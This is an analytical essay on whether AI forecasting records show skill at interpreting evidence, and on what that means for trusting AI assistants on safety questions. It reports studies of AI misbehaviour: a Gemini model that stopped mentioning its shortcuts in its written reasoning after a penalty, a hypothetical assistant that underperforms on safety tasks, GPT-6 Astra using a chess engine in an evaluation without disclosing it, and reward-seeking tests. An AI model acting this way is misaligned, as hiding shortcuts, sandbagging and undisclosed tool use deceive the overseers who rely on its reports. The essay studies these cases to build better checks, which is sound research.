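Results in natural science have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. These scores are too low for memorisation to have helped much.

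The experts were clearly better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% where they thought it least feasible to about 80% where they thought it most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings. Agents in CausalDS had similar trouble deciding when to abstain. For a laboratory, knowing which predictions to trust may matter more than the average score. A scientist could skip some experiments by relying on the experts' predictions, but could not tell from the models' ratings which of their predictions to trust.

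Luo and colleagues had found the opposite, that models were right more often when they were more confident. They measured confidence using the models' internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence. The *SciPredict* questions were also much harder. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Which findings will replicate

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result holds. Predicting the outcome comes closer to interpreting evidence, because the forecaster already has the original result and must judge how much to trust it. The outcome is also uncertain. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated tests of 274 published claims and confirmed 151 (55%).

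People can predict reasonably well whether a research claim will replicate. In a large American research programme called SCORE, two ways of pooling human judgements were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that three automated systems in the same programme roughly matched the spread of human judgements but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

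The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated methods and reported the results in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The baseline was 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. The last column compares the 20% of claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate with the 20% they rated least likely.

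| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Teams in the second round could train on the outcomes of the first, which probably helped. The third round moved to research on health behaviour, where only 46% of claims replicated, and the predictions were too optimistic. The methods still separated strong claims from weak ones, so the loss was mainly in calibration. According to the figures in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, half the teams in round two got at least 63% of claims right. That is well below the 76% and 78% for people, though on different claims. The Center for Open Science thinks automated prediction will be useful for evaluating research only when scores are consistently below 0.20.

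Predicting research results well may require little understanding of the studies. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) tests predictive power, a simple statistical measure that uses no knowledge of psychology or economics, on 70 studies. The measure did as well as prediction markets in which people had bet on the outcomes, scoring 0.216 against the markets' 0.220.

A successful replication also doesn't mean that the original explanation was right. On the invented farmland, irrigated fields lost less soil than dry ones because they lay on better ground. A team that repeated the survey would find the same difference. A forecaster who gave the finding a 95% chance of replicating would be correct, even though the claim that irrigation protects soil is false. Randomized experiments don't have this problem, but much research is observational.

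### When prediction earns credit for explanation

GPT-4's record on survey experiments raises the question of whether a system that predicts people's behaviour has explained it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that it hasn't. The paper distinguishes between predicting what people choose, writing a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what actually produced it. Success at the first two doesn't establish the third, because a model could pass the same tests by predicting the choice and then making up a plausible reason for it.

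Wang gives the example of a model that predicts how people bet and generates the explanation that they dislike losses. Suppose most people refuse a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. They may dislike losing money or dislike uncertainty of any kind. Both explanations predict the refusal, and a model trained on psychology textbooks can generate either one fluently.

An account must meet four conditions to count as an explanation. It must specify what it explains, such as sensitivity to losses, rather than list every mechanism that might later fit. The evidence must distinguish it from weaker rivals, including a program that is given the choice and then makes up a reason for it. The test must suit the claim. For example, a claim about attention might call for eye-tracking, while a claim about losses might call for changing what counts as a loss. Finally, researchers must credit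 the account only for the tasks and people they tested.

Wang accepts the objection that human explanations would fail too, and cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the result of a person's choice and the person gave convincing reasons for a choice they had never made. For Wang, this is why psychologists treat what people say about their motives as data to be checked, and a model's explanations should be treated the same way. A false reason can still be useful to a reader, but a scientist who wants to change people's behaviour needs the true one.

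A better reply is that if a model keeps predicting correctly when someone changes the situation in new ways, its success is evidence that it has the right explanation, since a wrong one should sooner or later give a wrong prediction. In the coin toss example, people could instead be offered a choice between a sure $100 and a toss for $210 or nothing. The gap between the possible outcomes is the same as before, but nobody can lose their own money. If people refused the first bet because they hate losses, many more should accept this one, whereas people who dislike uncertainty should still refuse.

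Suppose researchers observe a change that had an 80% chance under the loss account and a 20% chance under the uncertainty account. The likelihood ratio is 4, so three independent tests with this result would multiply the odds in favor of the loss account by 64. A thousand correct predictions about bets like the original one would not change the odds, because both accounts predict the same refusals.

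The reply is right about this. Wang largely agrees, listing interventions among the best evidence for an explanation. Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents also supports the point.

It is still disputed whether a model's successful predictions support the explanation it gives for them. The predictions may come from patterns the model can't describe, while the explanation comes from a textbook. The success would then be evidence for whatever produced the predictions, but not for the written explanation. One way to test the written explanation, which Chauhan used for the drag law, is to have the model state it in advance and have another person or a separate program derive predictions for the new situations from that statement alone. If those predictions succeed where the rival explanation's fail, their success supports the stated explanation.

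By this standard, GPT-4's social science record is better evidence than a record of predicting people's habits, because every effect came from an experiment and some of the studies were unpublished. It suggests that the model had learned something about how people respond to messages. But GPT-4 simulated answers without offering a theory of persuasion, so there was no explanation to test. An explanation that implied effects twice as large as the real ones would also need correcting.

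### Predicting a result and then interpreting it

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both abilities in one model. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions about whether each would happen, by what mechanism and when. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, and the other five models scored between 45% and 53%. Always answering no would have scored 57%.

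Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about science without being able to forecast it. Part of this gap between reasoning and forecasting probably comes from the questions. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a particular kind of compound strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 said no, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. This is sensible reasoning about a base rate, but it failed because the question would not have existed if no one had published the finding.

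GPT-5.4 also did no better than chance (50%) on advances from before its training data ended, though it had presumably read about some of them. If having seen the answer doesn't help, the question is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts. All six models were near chance, so we can't tell from their scores whether the ones that understood mechanisms better were also better at predicting advances.

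Llama 3.3 was the worst of the six models at choosing mechanisms and the best at predicting dates, while GPT-5.4 was the best at mechanisms and did much worse on dates. This difference may not mean that the two tasks require separate skills, because Llama's typical guess was in mid-2025, near the middle of the period the advances came from. It could have scored well by defaulting to dates around then.

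Choosing a mechanism also differs from interpreting data, because the models never saw any results. No one appears to have published a study in which a model predicts a study's outcome, then receives the full data and has its analysis scored, so nobody knows whether models that predict outcomes better also analyze data better. Researchers could test this with the benchmarks based on whole analyses of published studies by first showing the model only the methods and asking it to predict the findings.

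Good predictions could help with the analysis, because a well-founded expectation is the right starting point for weighing new data. They could also make it worse if a model keeps its expectation regardless of the data, as happened with the models that judged a drink by its brand name whatever the health data showed. Studies with surprising results would be the most useful test, because a model that repeats its expectation would give a different answer from one that uses the data.

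## What a forecasting record says about trusting an AI assistant on safety questions

Suppose a developer trains a new version of a model and finds that it cheats less on tests than the old one. A safety researcher might ask an AI assistant whether the next version will also pass the test, why the cheating fell, and whether the same training would reduce cheating in other models or after release. The assistant's forecasting record is most relevant to the first question, because the answer is a prediction about a test result that will soon be known.

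Explaining why the cheating fell is a causal question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It aims to help developers remove the cause of a bad trait.

Predicting whether a result will hold elsewhere takes skill in both forecasting and interpreting evidence. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for reward-seeking, in which a model puts satisfying whatever produces its reward, such as the program that grades it, ahead of doing the task. They used invented documents to teach a model which behavior its grader favors and which behavior is favored by another authority, such as its users or the law. They did this at different stages of training to see whether the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences. The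 blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. A forecaster could have estimated the chance of that from how often such results replicate. A better estimate would require some idea of what produced reward-seeking in the original model and whether Olmo 3's training had it too.

### Fewer admitted shortcuts

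Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which the obvious explanation of a result was wrong. A training run penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly then fell by 61%.

The 61% drop covers only shortcuts that the model wrote about, so it doesn't show that the model took 61% fewer shortcuts. A model can lower this figure by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. To tell which happened, researchers need to compare what the model wrote with a record of what it did, such as the code it submitted. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

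| Explanation | Shortcuts discussed openly | Share taken without mention |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes fewer shortcuts | Fall | Stays near 11% |
| The tasks offer fewer shortcuts | Fall | Stays near 11% |
| The model stops writing about its shortcuts | Fall | Rises |
| Google's result | Fell by 61% | Rose to 36.4% |

All three explanations predict the fall, so its likelihood ratio between any two of them is near 1. The rise in unmentioned shortcuts, rather than the fall, shows that the model had become less open.

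The result doesn't show that the model's behaviour stayed the same, because more than one explanation may be partly true. Suppose both figures describe shortcuts that the model actually took. For every 100 it took before the penalty, it discussed about 89 and left out about 11. Afterwards it took about 54, of which it discussed about 35 (63.6%) and left out about 20. It would then have taken about 46% fewer shortcuts, while the number it didn't mention nearly doubled. If the 61% also covers shortcuts that the model considered and rejected, the total may not have fallen at all.

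Penalising something usually makes it less common, so a forecaster who knew none of this could reasonably have given a 95% chance that openly discussed shortcuts would fall. The squared gap for that forecast is 0.0025, an excellent score, whichever explanation is right. A developer who then accepted the wrong explanation might apply the same penalty to later models and lose a way of noticing when they cheat. Google cites the case in explaining why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that written reasoning can leave out part of how a model reached its answer, so an assistant that knew the research had reason to doubt.

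### AI assistants in research work

How much a weakness in interpretation matters depends on which work researchers give an AI assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Interpretation is most obvious in analysis, but deciding what to try next also depends on what earlier results meant. OpenAI said that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. Agents also needed help with longer tasks, with someone stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

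Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Monitoring a run may involve noticing that something has gone wrong, which mostly requires knowing what to expect, or working out why, which is interpretation. We can't tell from one success rate how good agents are at each.

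The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. Suppose agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If researchers raise the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72%, overall success rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved.

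An experiment can rule this out by giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model therefore seems to help more, at least on a task whose result can be timed.

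Progress is less clear on tasks where someone has to judge the result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks involve interpretation, since an evaluation is useful only if its results would favour one account of a model over another, and scoring an argument means judging how well its reasons support its conclusion.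 But neither task is the same as analysing data, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well models do that.

Other reports have similar findings but don't isolate interpretation. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers complained about their agents' research judgement but also said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do Epoch AI's regular work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% across tasks as different as graphic design and planning research projects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, but that people are still involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly.

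People with access to confidential information can also find such evidence ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessors wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. An assistant that set out the possible interpretations would be a better guide to that question than one that gave a single confident answer.

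### Skill that a model might not apply

A model could do well on a test of ability and still hold back on the real task. For example, its training might have taught it to avoid certain kinds of work, and it might do that work badly instead of openly refusing. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon considers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

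Suppose an assistant completes 16% of a set of hard tasks when the instructions describe them as ordinary research, but only 10% when the same tasks are described as safety research. A user who saw only the safety work might attribute the failures to the difficulty of the tasks.

An AI assistant that held back only on safety work could still have an excellent forecasting record and do well on causal benchmarks about farms and greenhouses, so those results wouldn't rule out that it was holding back.

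A laboratory could test whether an assistant interprets evidence differently when the topic is safety by giving it the same dataset under two descriptions, one about safety and one about something neutral. The laboratory would need roughly 500 independent graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the 5% significance level.

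### What a high forecasting score implies

If forecasting and interpretation go together to some extent, a good record should raise our estimate of how well an assistant interprets evidence. How far depends on the correlation between them. Suppose that both skills follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter. If the correlation is r, a system with a forecasting score of z has

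expected interpretation = r × z

standard deviation around it = √(1 − r²).

A system that scores two standard deviations above average does better than about 98% of systems. The correlations in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured the real correlation well.

| Assumed correlation | Expected interpretation | Standard deviation | Range containing 95% of such systems | Chance of being below average |
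|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.98 | −1.5 to +2.3 | 34% |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.87 | −0.7 to +2.7 | 12% |
| 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.60 | +0.4 to +2.8 | 0.4% |

If the correlation between forecasting skill and skill at interpreting evidence is 0.2, the outstanding forecaster is only slightly more likely to interpret evidence well than a system chosen at random. Even at 0.5, one in eight such systems would be worse than average at interpreting evidence. At 0.8, the forecasting record nearly rules that out, but the system could still be anywhere from a little above average to exceptional.

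The estimate should use the correlation between skill at interpreting evidence and the measured forecasting score, which partly reflects luck. If the underlying skills correlate at 0.5 and the score has a reliability of 0.64, that correlation is 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4, and the expected value falls from +1.0 to +0.8.

The correlation between forecasting and interpreting evidence also depends on which systems we compare. A correlation of 0.8 across all language models might mostly reflect the difference between small old models and large new ones, but a researcher usually chooses among the leaders. If forecasting skill varies only a third as much among the leaders as it does across all models, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.41. A small lead in forecasting is then nearly useless for choosing the better interpreter. Even at a correlation of 0.5, an assistant that scores 0.2 standard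 deviations higher than another at forecasting has only a 53% chance of also being better at interpreting evidence.

### Track records or direct tests

The main argument for relying on track records, rather than on explanations that nobody can check, comes from Tetlock's work on experts. The specialists in *Expert Political Judgment* held evidence to stricter standards when it went against their politics, and an articulate expert can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A scored forecast leaves less room for either. Language models are, if anything, more articulate than the experts, and in WorldReasoner their causal accounts of wrong forecasts were often nearly as good as their accounts of right ones.

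People who work on AI for epistemics (using AI to help people form more accurate beliefs) can also argue that AI systems are easier than experts to judge by their forecasts. A pundit might make a few dozen testable predictions in a career, whereas a developer can put thousands of questions to one model and then give every user that same model. Nobody has to write an answer key for forecasts, either. Direct tests of interpretation usually need one, and experts who analyse the same data often disagree about the answer.

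One reply to the Gemini example is that an assistant's record would have shown whether it understood what the penalty did if it had forecast both the number of discussed shortcuts and the share of unmentioned ones. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this in principle, since an agent that copes with enough different changes must have learned the causes. The problem may therefore be that forecasters answer the wrong questions, and a record of predicting the effects of training changes would be much more useful than a record of predicting elections.

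I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes.

 

Records of that kind hardly exist yet. Most scored questions are about events that resolve within months and that no forecaster can influence, and a forecaster can score well on many of them by copying a market price. Direct tests of interpretation can include questions that ordinary forecasting leaves out, such as whether the data identify an effect at all. In CausalDS, agents with almost identical prediction errors differed widely on that question, and all of them gave intervals that were too narrow. Direct tests also have weaknesses, including small simulated worlds and answer keys that a model may have memorised.

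The choice between a short direct test of interpretation and a forecasting record depends partly on how closely each correlates with true skill at interpretation. Suppose that skill has a standard deviation of 1 across systems, and that the test has a reliability of 0.5, so its scores correlate with skill at about 0.71. Estimating skill from the test alone leaves a standard deviation of 0.71 around the estimate, compared with 0.87 for a forecasting record that correlates with skill at 0.5. Even this noisy test is therefore more informative than the record. Using both reduces the standard deviation to 0.65, provided their errors are unrelated. The record is the better guide only if its correlation with skill is above 0.71, which would be surprising among leading systems.

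### Checks a laboratory can run

The most direct check is to give the assistant data with a planted cause. A laboratory could train pairs of small models that differ in one known respect, such as a penalty on written reasoning, and ask the assistant to use the logs to explain why the models behave differently. Some datasets should contain a false lead, and some should contain no effect at all, because an assistant that always finds a cause would otherwise score well. A small set of datasets gives only a rough estimate, since an assistant that is right on 17 of 20 could have a true success rate from about 62% to 97%. Planted causes may also be simpler than those that arise by accident in real training.

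An assistant can also list rival explanations before it sees the results and estimate how probable each possible result would be under each explanation. The table of explanations for the Gemini result is a simple version of this. If someone had written it before the training run, it would have shown that researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right by counting only openly discussed shortcuts, and that they needed to measure unmentioned ones too. It would also have made it harder to change an explanation afterwards to fit the data. The assistant should reserve some probability for "none of these", because the list may leave out the true cause.

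Assistants should get credit for abstaining when the data can't answer the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining earns 0. An assistant that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, an assistant should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This rule rewards caution whatever its cause, including doubt about arithmetic. To test whether the assistant recognises when the data cannot identify an effect, evaluators have to include such cases, give a point for abstaining on them, and penalise abstaining on problems that can be solved from the data.

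Independent reanalysis, in which a second analyst gets the raw data but not the assistant's conclusion, can catch errors that the assistant didn't notice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) shows how much reanalysis can change the interpretation of a result. It audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of coding ability, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If a model failed every broken task, a score of 63% would mean that it had solved 90% of the sound ones. In mathematics, OpenAI published a set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument, according to The Rundown AI. A written proof contains everything a checker needs, but a conclusion about why a model changed may depend on data that nobody collected.

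Agreement between two analysts is less reassuring if they share blind spots. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases. If half of each one's errors come from a shared misconception, both are wrong at least 10% of the time. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same text, may well share misconceptions in this way.

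Where possible, the best check is to have the assistant predict the result of an experiment on which the rival explanations disagree, and then run it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, ran such an experiment on GPT-6 Astra. The instructions said that the evaluation would measure "your ability" to play chess, but Astra had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Astra may have been cheating, or it may have assumed that its ability included its tools. Hoang then linked the phrase to a definition that limited it to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In five more games, Astra read the definition, did not use the engine, and lost.

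Astra's leaving the engine alone in five games in a row is strong evidence against the view that it uses the engine whatever its instructions are. If it left the engine alone in only one game in ten, this would happen once in 100,000 attempts. The five games are much weaker evidence that Astra had honestly misunderstood, because a model that cheats whenever the rules give it an excuse would also stop once the excuse was gone. If a model that had misunderstood would leave the engine alone in 90% of games, and one that had used the excuse would do so in 80%, the five games multiply the odds in favour of a misunderstanding by only 1.8. A further experiment could keep the vague wording and ask Astra afterwards how it chose its moves, since a model that had misunderstood would have no reason to hide its use of the engine.

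An assistant that often predicts the results of such experiments correctly has shown that it can both forecast and interpret evidence. That record would be a better reason to trust it on safety questions than a high place on a forecasting leaderboard.

### Outcomes that nobody can rerun

Some of the most important safety questions don't allow this check. A laboratory can't release a dangerous system several times under different safeguards to see which ones matter. If it delays a release and nothing goes wrong, it can't find out what would have happened without the delay.

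A single outcome is also weak evidence of who understood the risk. Suppose one assistant gives a 10% chance that a new system will cause a serious incident in its first year, and another gives 2%. If there is no incident, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower estimate is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. It would take about 27 independent releases without an incident to reach 10 to 1. An incident would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but that evidence would come only after the harm. Neither result would show whether an assistant had the right reasons for its estimate.

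Forecasts about distant outcomes can't be scored in time to help anyone choose an assistant. No one can score a 2026 forecast about 2035 until 2035, and developers will have replaced the model that made it long before then.

Researchers can run smaller experiments instead, such as testing whether more capable models conceal more of their shortcuts after the same penalty. The results apply to a future system only if the same causes operate in it. An assistant can state that assumption and other analysts can criticise it, but nobody can test it directly until the system exists.
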